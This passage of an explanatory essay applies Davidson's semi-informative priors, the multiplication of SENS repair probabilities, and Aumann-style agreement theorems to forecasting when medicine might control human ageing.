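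Another of his classes was famous mathematical conjectures, of which mathematicians had been solving about one in 170 per year. With N = 170, the chance for ageing is 18 percent. Davidson had better data for this class than for any other, but he considered it the least informative because he doubted that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI. Using a past rate also means assuming that researchers' tools will stay much the same, and optimists about ageing expect the tools of biology to change.

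Davidson also checked for estimates that were too generous. If scientists are trying to build ten world-changing technologies and each has a small N, one should arrive every few years, which doesn't happen. He settled on an N of 100 to 1,000 for AGI. The same range would give 4 to 25 percent for ageing, though the two problems may not be equally hard.

### When the count starts, and what counts as a trial

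Someone could reasonably start the count before 2002. In 1956 the chemist Denham Harman proposed that reactive molecules called free radicals cause ageing, which gave researchers a mechanism to target. Alchemists were looking for an elixir of life long before that, and Davidson gives the elixir as an example of a goal that might call for a much earlier start. If ageing research continues the alchemists' project, the count should include thousands of failures.

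Counting every ancient year as a full trial exaggerates those failures, however, because research then was so slow. Davidson's correction is to weight each year by how much technological progress took place in it. Measured by growth in French income per head, the whole period from 5000 BC to 1956 is worth only 139 modern years. Other measures that he tried, population and economic growth, gave 168 and 220. For ageing, with 2067 as the deadline, the start date has these effects:

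| Start of the count | Failed trials by 2026 | N = 2 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 24 | 62% | 25% | 4% |
| 1956 | 70 | 37% | 20% | 4% |
| 5000 BC, years weighted by progress | 209 | 16% | 12% | 3% |
| 5000 BC, all years equal | about 7,000 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

The start date matters a great deal to a forecaster who began as an optimist but hardly at all to one who began as a pessimist, unless the pessimist counts ancient years in full. This is because the formula depends on m only through the sum N + m. Starting in 1956 with N = 54 gives exactly the same forecasts as starting in 2002 with N = 100. So a forecaster can account for the failures before 2002 by choosing a larger N or an earlier start, but if she does both, she counts them twice.

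A trial doesn't have to be a year, either. Ten years in which a thousand laboratories work on ageing should count for more than ten years in which five do. Davidson's preferred alternative is to count a trial each time the total research done so far grows by 1 percent. He justifies this with a standard economic model of research,

dA/dt = δ L A^φ

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ measures how far earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder. If φ is less than 1, as the evidence on twentieth-century research suggests, each 1 percent increase in total research raises A by a fixed percentage. Davidson then assumes that each such increase in A has the same unknown chance of producing the breakthrough.

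To keep the two kinds of trial comparable, Davidson sets the first-trial chance so that a field growing at a typical rate gets the same answer as before. For the typical rate he uses 4.3 percent a year, the average growth of American research effort from 1930 to 2014. A year of growth at that rate contains about 4.2 trials. If ageing research has been growing at 10 percent a year and continues to, each year contains about 9.6 trials and counts as 2.3 ordinary years. The chance by 2067 then rises from 25 to 38 percent for N = 100, and from 4 to 8 percent for N = 1,000. If the field grows at only 2 percent a year, the chance for N = 100 falls from 25 to 15 percent. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 rose from 4 to 8 percent when he switched from years to researchers, and to 15 percent when he switched to the computing power used to train AI systems.

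Measuring effort by money spent lets us compare the dated claim with the funded one. Suppose the world has spent $5 billion on controlling ageing, an invented figure. If it keeps spending $250 million a year, the total will have doubled about 1.6 times by 2067. At $1 billion a year, it will have doubled about 3.2 times. Quadrupling the annual budget therefore only about doubles the number of trials, and so at most roughly doubles the probability. De Grey's belief that money is the main obstacle requires a different model, in which the remaining steps are known and each has a price.

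### Objections and replies

A reader of Davidson's announcement, defending the plain Laplace rule, correctly argued that the length of a trial hardly matters after several decades of failure. For ageing, replacing years with days changes the Laplace figure for 2067 only from 62 to 63 percent. He also argued that the rule's absurdly high probability of success in the first year hardly matters by then. But it still matters for ageing after only 24 failures, where using N = 100 instead of N = 2 lowers the figure from 62 to 25 percent.

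Davidson's better reply considers the possibility that medicine can never control ageing. If we give this a 20 percent probability and Laplace's rule the other 80 percent, the 24 failures in a row count heavily in favour of "never", because they had a probability of only 1/25 under Laplace's rule. By Bayes' rule, the probability of "never" rises to 86 percent, and the chance of success by 2067 falls to about 9 percent. If we use N = 100 instead, the 24 failures had a probability of 80 percent, so "never" rises only to 24 percent, and the chance of success by 2067 is 19 percent. The more modest starting point gives the higher forecast because someone who expected quick success should lose much more confidence when it doesn't come.

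The same reader suspected Davidson of counting the failures twice. We call a goal "highly ambitious" partly because people have failed to reach it, so someone who chooses a large N for that reason and then updates on the failures is using the same evidence again. Davidson answered that AGI would have looked highly ambitious in 1956 too, but he conceded that hindsight might have made his range too pessimistic. His defence is stronger for ageing, since anyone in 2002 could see that every earlier attempt had failed.

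Laplace's rule also assumes that each trial has the same chance of success, but research builds on itself, so success in 2003 was far less likely than success in 2043. Davidson tested versions in which a project needs several independent achievements. With the chance of success over the first hundred years held fixed, these versions moved probability from the early years to later ones, and his estimate for AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2 percent to between 5.4 and 6.9 percent. These versions treat the number of missing achievements as unknown. If we knew that three independent breakthroughs were all still missing, the 20 percent from Laplace's rule would fall to 0.8 percent. Any forecast based on the seven repairs in SENS has to account for this drop and for how independent the repairs are.

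A commenter on LessWrong's *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the framework, rejected the whole idea, arguing that research has no clear-cut "first trial" and that it makes no sense to give one a probability. That is a fair description of research, but a forecaster doesn't need to think about the first trial. She can state how long she would have expected the project to take, treat that as the median, and use it to set N. Her median is still a subjective guess, and two people with the same list of past technologies may reasonably choose values several times apart. The number of imaginary successes is also a choice. Using half a success instead of one makes failures count for more and lowers the 25 percent estimate for N = 100 to 20 percent.

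The most important limitation is that the method deliberately leaves out evidence of progress. Davidson left out evidence about how well AI systems worked, and he meant his overall estimate of 8 percent for AGI by 2036 as a starting point for people who would then add it. The equivalent for ageing leaves out every mouse experiment and clinical trial. It also can't easily distinguish between similar goals, such as a life expectancy of 100 and full escape velocity, because the same past cases apply to both. And it overstates the chance of success in the next few years, because we would already be able to see treatments that were so close. A forecaster who is sure that nothing will arrive before 2035 can count the years 2027 to 2034 as failures in advance. For N = 100, that lowers the figure for 2067 from 25 to 20 percent.

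Davidson also did not know whether the method produces calibrated forecasts. He proposed checking what it would have forecast for the inventions that people in 1920 expected to be important, but left that for future work.

### Working backwards from a forecast

The formula is more reliable for testing other people's probabilities than for producing one's own. Setting it equal to a stated probability P for 2067 and solving for N gives N = 41/P − 64. A sceptic who gives 1 percent must have an N of about 4,000, so she would have to have thought in 2002 that there was an even chance of control of ageing taking more than 4,000 years. She may have good biological reasons for that, but the failures since 2002 aren't a reason, because they barely change the estimate when N is large. For N = 1,000, the chance of success in 41 trials is 3.9 percent whether or not the 24 failures are counted.

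The method also limits optimistic forecasts. Even N = 2, which absurdly assumes a 50 percent chance of success in the first year, gives only 62 percent by 2067. For Kurzweil's date of 2032, it gives 6/31, or 19 percent, and N = 100 gives 5 percent. Anyone more confident than that needs evidence about particular treatments and how close they are to working.

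## Estimating from the parts of the engineering problem

Evidence about particular treatments comes in through the inside view. An engineer lists everything that has to work, estimates the chance of each part, and combines the estimates. For three parts, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose each of a rocket's three stages fires correctly on 95 percent of flights. If the stages fail independently, the rocket reaches orbit on 0.95³, or 86 percent, of flights. If the only cause of failure is a bad batch of fuel that ruins all three stages, they either all fire or all fail, so the rocket reaches orbit on 95 percent of flights.

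### Multiplying the seven repairs

SENS suits this method because de Grey has already divided ageing into parts. In *Modest and dramatic human life extension* (2006), he described a comprehensive panel of interventions that would work together. Suppose that controlling ageing requires all seven SENS repairs, that each has the same chance of working by a given date, and that they succeed or fail independently. The chance that all seven work by that date is the chance for one raised to the seventh power.

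| Chance of each repair | Chance that all seven work | Chance that at least five work |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 97% |
| 80% | 21% | 85% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 23% |

A biologist who is 80 percent confident about every repair sounds like an optimist, but she should give the whole plan only 21 percent.

The estimate depends heavily on whether the plan needs all seven repairs. In his 2025 conference talk *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation*, de Grey pointed out that several treatments each lengthen life a little in normal, middle-aged mice. If any one kind of unrepaired damage were enough to kill mice at the usual age, repairing a different kind wouldn't help them. But when his foundation combined four treatments in 1,000 mice, the gain was only about four months, roughly what the drug rapamycin achieves alone when given late in life. He concluded that "there are lots of boxes you have to tick". A few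 repairs may be enough to add a few years of life, but escape velocity may need nearly all of them.

### Parts that succeed or fail together

The seven repairs are not independent. Estep, Kaeberlein and colleagues noted in *Life Extension Pseudoscience and the SENS Plan* (2006) that three of de Grey's therapies depend on gene therapy that reaches a large share of the body's cells. The first would prevent cancer by deleting the genes that cells use to lengthen their telomeres, the caps on chromosomes. The second would repair mitochondria, and the third would give cells microbial enzymes to digest their waste. Estep and colleagues saw this dependence as a reason for doubt, because the best methods of the time were many orders of magnitude less precise than the cancer therapy requires.

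The shared requirement also changes the combined probability. Suppose good enough gene delivery has a 50 percent chance of arriving by the deadline. If it arrives, each of the three therapies has a 90 percent chance of working, and if it doesn't, none of them works. Each therapy then has a 45 percent chance. Someone who treats them as independent gets 0.45³, or 9 percent, for all three. The correct figure is 0.5 × 0.9³, or 36 percent. If the other four repairs have a 90 percent chance each, the whole plan has a 24 percent chance of working instead of 6 percent. The chance that all three therapies fail also rises, from 17 percent to 50 percent.

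One repair can also make another harder. Estep and colleagues cited evidence that stem cells need one of the genes de Grey wants to delete, for a function unrelated to telomere length. If so, his defence against cancer would make it harder to replace lost cells. If two repairs each have a 90 percent chance of working and are independent, the chance that both work is 81 percent. If success with one cuts the chance of the other to 50 percent, the chance of both falls to 45 percent.

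Alternative routes push the estimate up. If each of the seven repairs has two independent routes, and each route has a 50 percent chance of working, then each repair has a 75 percent chance and the chance that all seven work rises from 0.8 percent to 13 percent. With three routes each, it rises to 39 percent. De Grey says that every category now has several approaches. For lost cells, for example, researchers can sometimes make a patient's remaining cells more like stem cells instead of transplanting new ones. But he thinks Parkinson's disease, which destroys a particular kind of neuron, will still need transplants. Routes that share a weakness, such as a need for gene delivery, add less than these figures suggest.

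### Two opposite errors

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six hurdles in *Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom* and gave Trump an even chance at each, which comes to 1/64. Trump won. That alone doesn't show the forecast was wrong, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and AI, argued that the method was at fault and named the error the *multiple-stage fallacy*.

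He identified several ways it goes wrong. People estimate each stage's probability as things look today, when they should estimate it assuming the earlier stages succeeded. If Trump had already won early primaries, for example, he would be a stronger candidate than Silver had assumed, so Silver should have put his chance at the next stage well above half. People also avoid giving any stage a probability near 100 percent, and they overlook ways of reaching the goal that skip a stage.

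The reluctance to use high probabilities matters most when the list of parts is long. NASA's James Webb Space Telescope had 344 points at which a single failure could have ended the mission. Someone who gave each point a 99 percent chance of going well would have given the telescope, which did work, about a 3 percent chance of success. A 90 percent chance overall requires about 99.97 percent at each point. Engineers can defend a probability that high only after years of testing, and nobody has tested the parts of SENS that thoroughly.

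The seven-repair estimate can go wrong in the same way. A sceptic who gives each repair a 50 percent chance of working by 2067 and multiplies the chances together gets 0.8 percent, which by the formula for past cases implies a median wait of more than 5,000 years. If he finds that absurd, he should ask how likely the seventh repair would be once the other six had worked. He might say 90 percent, because biologists would by then have solved gene delivery and much else. That answer would mean the repairs are not independent, as his multiplication assumed.

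The opposite error is the *conjunction fallacy*, in which people judge a detailed story to be more probable than one of its parts. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although its scenario could happen only if the first group's did too.

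People are prone to this error when a forecast about ageing is told as a story. Suppose a company wins approval for a rejuvenating drug in 2034, governments pay for everyone over 50 to take it, and life expectancy passes 100 by 2060. Each step makes the next easier to imagine, so adding steps makes the story more convincing even though it also makes the story less likely.

Estimating the parts of a story separately corrects the conjunction fallacy, but doing it badly produces the multiple-stage fallacy. The error to look for therefore depends on how someone reached the number. An enthusiast who judged a scenario as a whole should estimate its steps separately. A sceptic who multiplied several middling probabilities should check that each is conditional on the ones before it, and look for routes to the same outcome that he left out. Multiplying is safest when the parts are independent and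 none of them can be replaced.

### Whether the list is complete

*SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging* (García-Barranquero and Pérez-González, 2025) explains that de Grey cut the original nine SENS categories of damage to seven by folding hormonal and immune ageing into the others. If each repair independently has a 90 percent chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 39 percent with nine categories and 48 percent with seven, though the merger didn't change the underlying biology. A forecaster who merges two categories should give the combined category a lower probability than she gave either one alone.

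A missing category is a more serious problem. The DNA in a cell's nucleus can change in sequence (a mutation) or in the chemical marks that control which genes are active (an *epimutation*). SENS addresses these changes only as causes of cancer. Estep and colleagues objected that de Grey's slogan "Only cancer matters" relied on work by researchers who thought mutations probably contribute to ageing. They also accused him of ruling out epimutations merely by grouping them with mutations. They argued that if either kind of change contributes to ageing within a normal lifetime, the seven repairs might not significantly lengthen life.

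De Grey replied that the only paper they had cited with data from three or more ages suggested that the changes slow down later in life. Estep (2006) answered in *Preston Estep et al. Dissent* that this was true only of mice with an abnormal chromosome. In the normal mice, genes that should have stayed silent grew more active at every age measured, in both tissues.

The following year, de Grey gave a theoretical argument in *Protagonistic pleiotropy* (2007). One cell with the wrong mutations can start a fatal tumour, but an organ can lose many cells before it fails. Evolution therefore had to make DNA repair extremely good to hold off cancer. De Grey argued that, as a result, cells collect too little DNA damage in a normal lifetime to cause harm other than cancer.

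Later evidence is mixed. In *Induced somatic mutation accumulation during skeletal muscle regeneration reduces muscle strength*, researchers deleted DNA repair genes in mice, whose muscles then built up extra mutations and became weaker. That is a harm other than cancer, though it came from an unnaturally high mutation load. In support of de Grey, *Germline burden of rare damaging variants negatively affects human healthspan and lifespan* estimates that the build-up of one especially damaging kind of mutation explains only a small part of the rise in illness and death with age.

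The most puzzling evidence comes from people with inherited defects in DNA repair. *Time's up* reports that some have far more mutations than normal but no obvious early ageing, while *The aging genome exhibits organized vulnerability to somatic mutations* describes others who age dramatically early. One possible explanation is that unrepaired DNA damage does more harm than the mutations left by faulty repair. Biostasis criticises de Grey for overlooking that kind of damage. If the criticism is right, SENS has a gap, though not exactly the one Estep and colleagues identified. *Somatic mutations and genome mosaicism in aging and disease* (Pan, Maslov and Vijg, 2026) still treats the role of mutations in general decline as an open question.

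The main rival to de Grey's list is the *hallmarks of ageing*, which Carlos López-Otín and colleagues published in 2013 and extended from nine items to twelve in 2023. The hallmarks include unstable DNA and altered chemical marks. A process counts as a hallmark if it appears in normal ageing, making it worse speeds ageing, and easing it slows ageing. García-Barranquero and Pérez-González judge SENS less strict about evidence and say its supporters often blame limited results on a lack of money.

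The hallmarks don't give a forecaster a better list of parts to multiply, though. They describe processes that contribute to ageing, and critics complain that the list doesn't rank them. The processes also affect one another. Mazin (2025), in *New Study Links Epigenetic Changes to Genetic Mutations*, reports evidence that mutations cause much of the change in chemical marks, so the two omissions that Estep and colleagues identified may partly overlap. According to *Challenges of proving a causal role of somatic mutations*, biologists still don't know whether ageing has many causes or is a cascade that begins with one. If it is a cascade, an early repair might make several others unnecessary.

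### How long people would live if only mutations remained

A paper in npj Aging, which the Russian institute Skoltech announced in July 2026, estimates how much the omission matters by calculating how long people would live if medicine removed every reversible part of ageing and left only mutations. According to the Russian site Лайфхакер, the calculation starts from the death rate of healthy 30-year-olds in Switzerland, which includes deaths from accidents and infections but not from the diseases of old age. At that rate, about one death a year for every 2,500 people, half the population would live past the age of 1,759.

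The researchers then modelled how mutations wear down each organ. Skoltech's *Researchers estimate the upper limit of human lifespan determined by somatic mutations* (2026) reports that mutations alone cut the median lifespan from 1,759 years to 156, and that combining the models of all the critical organs gave a range of 146 to 194 years. Neurons and heart muscle cells set the limit because the body hardly replaces them. The liver, which renews its cells, could work for thousands of years.

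These figures depend on the assumption that nobody finds a way to repair mutations or replace the cells that carry them. The model also leaves out the effects of failing organs on one another. The biologist João Pedro de Magalhães told BBC Science Focus (*We’ve found the true limit on how long humans can live*) that the model "relies on several speculative assumptions". He suspects that ageing comes mostly from how cells are programmed, and thinks reprogramming them could let people live for 20,000 years. Dmitrii Kriukov, who led the study, calls the result a mathematical estimate and "not a verdict of inevitability" (ScienceAlert, *Ultimate Limit of the Human Lifespan May Be Identified, Study Suggests*).

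If the model is roughly right, each side in the 2006 dispute has a point. De Grey and his colleagues had ruled out harm from mutations, other than cancer, "within anything approaching a normal life span", and the model's median lifespan of 156 years is consistent with that. But Kriukov warns that mutations may become critical in combination with other kinds of damage. Mutations would also be an obstacle to de Grey's 1,000-year lifespan, unless doctors could replace neurons without destroying the memories they hold.

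So a forecaster can multiply the probabilities of the seven repairs by an eighth, the chance that nothing important is missing. This chance should depend on the claim. She might set it at 80 percent for adding thirty years of life and 30 percent for stopping ageing indefinitely. If each repair has a 90 percent chance, the first claim gets 38 percent and the second 14 percent.

### Arguing from what already exists

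De Grey cites hundred-year-old cars as proof that regular repair can keep a machine running far longer than its designers intended. Living things are closer examples. Bowhead whales can live for 200 years, according to Medical Brief. The *germline*, the line of cells that produces eggs and sperm, has continued without a break since life began, and a 40-year-old's baby starts at age zero. These examples support the claim that life extension is possible, which neither side denies.

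Long-lived animals and the germline are much weaker evidence about what engineers can build. A whale is built for long life from conception, whereas doctors must treat a person who is already 60. The germline isn't perfectly renewed. Each newborn has about 60 new mutations, according to Pan and colleagues, and the line survives partly because embryos with the worst errors die. Doctors can't use that kind of selection to repair a patient's brain, because they can't discard the brains that fail.

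The examples are even weaker evidence about dates. Whales lived as long in 1826 as they do now, so their lifespans don't favour 2060 over 2260 as the date when medicine controls ageing. They can raise the probability of control by a given date only by ruling out the possibility that it never happens. Suppose someone gives a 20 percent chance that control is impossible and a 20 percent chance that it arrives by 2067. If the whale evidence convinces her that control is possible, she should raise the second figure to 25 percent.

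Engineers may also reach the same goal by a different route. Bacteria on the roots of beans turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia at ordinary temperatures. The process Fritz Haber demonstrated in 1909 used a metal catalyst, temperatures of several hundred degrees and very high pressure. Knowing how the bacteria made ammonia would have done little to help a forecaster predict when factories could make it.

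A dispute about nanotechnology concerned how much the existence of one machine proves about whether others can be built. The engineer K. Eric Drexler had proposed *molecular assemblers*, machines that would build products by moving reactive molecules into position. In Scientific American in 2001, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley objected that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat to fit into the space where a reaction happens, and that atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and cited the *ribosome*, the part of a cell that builds proteins, as proof that a molecular machine can assemble other molecules precisely.

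In their 2003 exchange in Chemical & Engineering News, Smalley accepted that ribosomes do this but pointed out that they work in water. He asked how a machine like that could make steel or a silicon crystal, which no living thing makes. Drexler answered that his assemblers would use conveyors and positioning devices instead of relying on molecules to drift through a liquid. That answered the objection about water but weakened the argument from the ribosome, since engineers would have to get every difference between the ribosome and the assembler right without an example to copy.

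Smalley's first objection also had a gap, because showing that one design fails doesn't show that every design fails. Similarly, Estep and colleagues gave good reasons to think that de Grey's cancer therapy, which deletes telomere genes throughout the body, would be dangerous, but other ways of preventing cancer might still work. A 2006 report by the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how well molecular manufacturing would perform.

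### The chance that the argument is wrong

Every estimate in this section depends on an argument that may itself be mistaken. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), gave a formula that takes account of this. Write X for the event and A for "the argument is sound". Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

An argument gives only P(X given A), the probability of an event if the argument is sound. Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster. If one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance when it does, the possibility of a mistake adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the calculated risk. The American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo in 1954 relied on a flawed calculation. Its designers expected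 four to eight megatons and got fifteen, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing.

For ageing, let X be control by 2067. The sceptic multiplied seven 50 percent chances to get 0.8 percent. Suppose he is 70 percent sure his argument is sound, meaning that ageing needs all seven repairs, that they are independent and that his estimates are right. If the argument is unsound, he uses the record of past projects, which gave roughly 20 percent.

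0.7 × 0.008 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.066

His credence should be about 6.6 percent, and more than nine-tenths of that comes from the possibility that he is wrong. He would have to be about 99 percent sure of the argument to keep his credence at 1 percent or below.

An optimist who gives each repair a 90 percent chance of working starts from a 48 percent chance that they all work. Suppose she is 60 percent sure her argument is right. The most likely flaw is that it misses a kind of damage, which would make success harder than the past record suggests, so she puts the chance of success at 5 percent if the argument is wrong.

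0.6 × 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.31

The sceptic and the optimist use different figures for P(X given not-A) because their arguments would probably fail in different ways. If the sceptic is wrong, he has most likely missed a shared cause or another route, and correcting that would raise his estimate. If the optimist has already multiplied by an eighth factor for missing damage, she should leave that possibility out of P(not-A) to avoid counting it twice.

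## Whether two rational people can hold different priors

The sceptic and the optimist in the last calculation finished at about 7 and 31 percent. Neither broke a rule of probability, and they may have read the same papers, but they started from different figures, such as the chance that a repair works. If two people start with the same prior and still disagree after comparing their probabilities, a famous theorem implies that at least one of them is reasoning incorrectly. It is harder to say whether rational people must start with the same prior.

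### Aumann's agreement theorem

Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge between them, those posteriors are equal. Something is *common knowledge* when both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. The result holds even if the two people have learned different things and don't know each other's evidence.

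To prove this, call the two people Ann and Ben, and consider all the possible worlds that their common knowledge leaves open. Ann's private information divides these worlds into groups, and she knows which group contains the real one. Because her probability for the event is common knowledge, it must be the same in every group, say 30 percent. The event therefore has a 30 percent chance across all the worlds together. Ben's information divides the same worlds into different groups, but the same reasoning shows that his probability also equals the event's chance across all of them, so it must be 30 percent too.

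The philosopher Harvey Lederman points out in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* that the proof needs assumptions missing from Aumann's statement of the theorem. For example, Ann and Ben must commonly know which prior they share and that both update it correctly. If Ann suspects that Ben started from a different prior, they can disagree even though they share one.

The agreement theorem's conclusion still roughly holds when its assumptions are slightly violated. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, prove that when two people's probabilities are nearly common knowledge, they can differ only by a limited amount, which depends on how close they are to being common knowledge. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) describes versions of the theorem that require people to be calibrated instead of perfectly Bayesian.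 Those versions are less useful for ageing, where nobody can check calibration.

### Talking until the numbers match

Suppose Ann and Ben are studying a drug that lengthened the lives of mice. They agree that there are nine equally likely explanations, numbered 1 to 9, and that the drug will work in people only if explanation 3 or 4 is correct. Ann learns from her experiment whether the correct explanation is one of 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Ben learns from his whether it is one of 1–4, one of 5–8, or 9. Each knows which experiment the other ran but not the result.

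The correct explanation is number 1. Ann knows it is one of 1–3, so she gives the drug a 1/3 chance. Ben knows it is one of 1–4, so he gives the drug a 1/2 chance. They take turns announcing their probabilities.

| Announcement | What the listener learns | Listener's new probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: 1/3 | Not 7–9, or she would have said 0 | Ben stays at 1/2 |
| Ben: 1/2 | Not 5 or 6, or he would now have said 0 | Ann stays at 1/3 |
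| Ann: 1/3 again | Not 4, or she would now have said 1 | Ben moves to 1/3 |

Ann's second announcement is the same as her first, but it changes Ben's mind. If the explanation had been number 4, she would have learned that from his announcement. In 1982 the economists Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that such exchanges always end in agreement when the two people share a prior and the number of possibilities is finite.

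Each of the two people treats the other's probability as evidence of what the other has seen, so they need not settle on a midpoint. A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* gives an example in which two people who already agree should both revise their probabilities. A coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and it lands on its favoured side 90 percent of the time. Someone flips it twice, and each person sees one flip, chosen at random, without knowing which flip the other saw. If both see heads, both are 90 percent sure that the coin favours heads. When one of them announces this, the other should move up to 94 percent, because they may have seen different flips.

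People can also agree on a probability without having combined everything they know. If two people each roll a fair die in private, both will give a 1/6 chance that the numbers match, whatever they rolled. Telling each other this probability would add nothing, but showing each other the dice would settle the question. Experts who all give 10 percent to the same claim about ageing may still learn a lot from one another's reasons.

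*The Complexity of Agreement*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, shows that two people with a common prior can bring their estimates within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of messages on the order of 1/(δε²). That number does not depend on how much they know. Aaronson had expected the opposite result, which would have suggested that real experts disagree only because they would need years to share what they know.

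Aaronson (2015), in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, limits how many messages two people with a shared prior need to exchange before their estimates are likely to be close. Under that prior, the variance of each person's estimate, a measure of how widely it could range, is at most 1/4 because the estimate lies between 0 and 1. As long as the chance that the estimates differ by at least ε is δ or more, each message raises the listener's variance by at least δε². The two variances can't add up to more than 1/2, so this can continue for at most about 1/(2δε²) messages. If Ann and Ben want at most a 10 percent chance of being ten or more percentage points apart, they need at most about 500 messages.

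Working out the right reply to each message is much harder than sending it. Aaronson also designed a procedure for people with limited computing power, but he called it impractical. Its running time grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), which equals a billion for the same ten-point target.

Actual arguments don't go like these exchanges. In one of Aaronson's examples, Bob gives useful quantum computers by 2050 a 5 percent chance, and Alice replies with 90 percent. If they share a prior, she should expect his next estimate to be 90 percent on average, but most people in her place would expect him to say 10 or 15. Two ideal reasoners with a common prior could never predict whether the other's next estimate will be above or below their own, but Cowen and Hanson (2004) report in *Are Disagreements Honest?* that people can do this in laboratory experiments, as in ordinary life.

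It is hard to show that particular people are irrational from a record of what they said. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) proves that almost any finite exchange of probabilities could be the start of a rational conversation. For example, two rational people could agree on 1/4 several times in a row and then both jump to 3/4. The only exceptions are exchanges in which one person claims complete certainty and the other doesn't immediately agree. So the long dispute between de Grey and his critics can't, by itself, prove that either side was irrational.

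### How far apart one prior can take two people

People with the same prior can reach very different probabilities before they talk, because they have different information. Burdzy and Pitman (2019), in *Bounds on the Probability of Radically Different Opinions*, asked how often this can happen.

If Ann and Ben are at least 90 points apart, one of them must be at 10 percent or below and the other at 90 percent or above, so whatever happens, one of them has made a confident mistake. If a person is calibrated, events she puts at 10 percent or below happen at most 10 percent of the time, and events she puts at 90 percent or above fail to happen at most 10 percent of the time. So if Ann and Ben are both calibrated, each makes such mistakes at most 10 percent of the time, and gaps this wide can occur at most 20 percent of the time.

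*Contradictory Predictions* (Burdzy and Pal, 2019) shows that if two people share a prior but have different information, the probabilities they give an event will differ by 1 − δ or more with probability at most 2δ/(1 + δ), for δ below 1/2. This bound can't be lowered.

| Gap between the two probabilities | Most often it can occur |
|---|---|
| 98 points or more, such as 1% and 99% | 4% |
| 90 points or more, such as 5% and 95% | 18% |
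| 80 points or more, such as 10% and 90% | 33% |
| 50 points or more, such as 10% and 60% | no limit |

A simple case reaches the 18 percent limit. Suppose there are eleven equally likely worlds, and a therapy for ageing works in two of them. In one of those two, only Ann sees the proof, and in the other, only Ben does. Anyone who hasn't seen proof has ten possible worlds left, and the therapy works in one of them, so they give it a 10 percent chance. In two of the eleven worlds, or about 18 percent of the time, one person says 100 percent and the other says 10.

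The limit disappears at 50 points because one person may know nothing and say 50 percent while the other has learned the answer. So this result doesn't rule out that a sceptic at 10 percent and an optimist at 60 percent began with the same prior. Burdzy and Pitman also showed that the average gap can't exceed 2p(1 − p), where p is the shared prior. If both started at 5 percent, the average gap is at most 9.5 points, and gaps of 50 points or more occur at most 19 percent of the time.

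The bound has stronger implications for a whole field that is split between probabilities near 0 and near 1. Suppose half the experts say 5 percent or less and the other half say 95 percent or more. Then more than half of all pairs of experts are at least 90 points apart. If all the experts had the same prior, such pairs could make up at most 18 percent of the total on average across questions, so a split like this could occur on at most 36 percent of questions. For camps at 1 and 99 percent, the figure is 8 percent. A single split might be one of the exceptions, but a field that splits this way on most questions must contain people with different priors or people who reason badly. Different information explains the split even less well once the experts have heard one another's probabilities.

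### Where priors come from

All these results assume a common prior. The economist Stephen Morris argued in 1995 that rationality doesn't require one. The standard axioms require each person's choices to be consistent with each other, but they don't limit how her probabilities compare with anyone else's. Economists accept that rational people can have different tastes, so they need a reason to rule out different priors. Faruk Gul, another economist, objected to the common prior assumption in 1998 because the stage at which people have a prior but no information exists only in the model.

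The economist Robin Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, tried to supply the missing reason. His argument has three premises:

1. A person's prior came from somewhere, such as her genes or her upbringing, and she can have beliefs about how that happened.
2. Her prior should be consistent with those beliefs. Suppose she imagines not yet knowing who will get which prior, and then learns the answer. Her probabilities should then match the prior she actually has. Hanson calls this *pre-rationality*.
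3. The processes that give people their priors treat them alike, and have nothing to do with most of the questions people argue about.

Write q for the beliefs she would have before learning who gets which prior. Hanson calls q her *pre-prior*. Let E be an event, such as medicine controlling ageing by 2100, and suppose that her prior is P and her sister's is P′. Pre-rationality requires

q(E given that she has P and her sister has P′) = P(E)

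q(E given that she has P′ and her sister has P) = P′(E)

If she thinks swapping the priors would make no difference to whether medicine controls ageing, the two left-hand sides are equal, so P(E) = P′(E) and the sisters must have the same prior for E.

Suppose one sister starts at 30 percent and the other at 10 percent because only the first inherited a gene for optimism. To keep her 30 percent, the first sister must believe that she was more likely to inherit the gene in worlds where ageing is easier to control. She must also believe that her sister's prior is correlated with the truth only through its correlation with her own. But siblings inherit genes at random, regardless of how easy ageing is to control. In a later post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson compares this to learning that someone had used a probe in your brain to change your prior at random. You would probably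 want to reverse the change.

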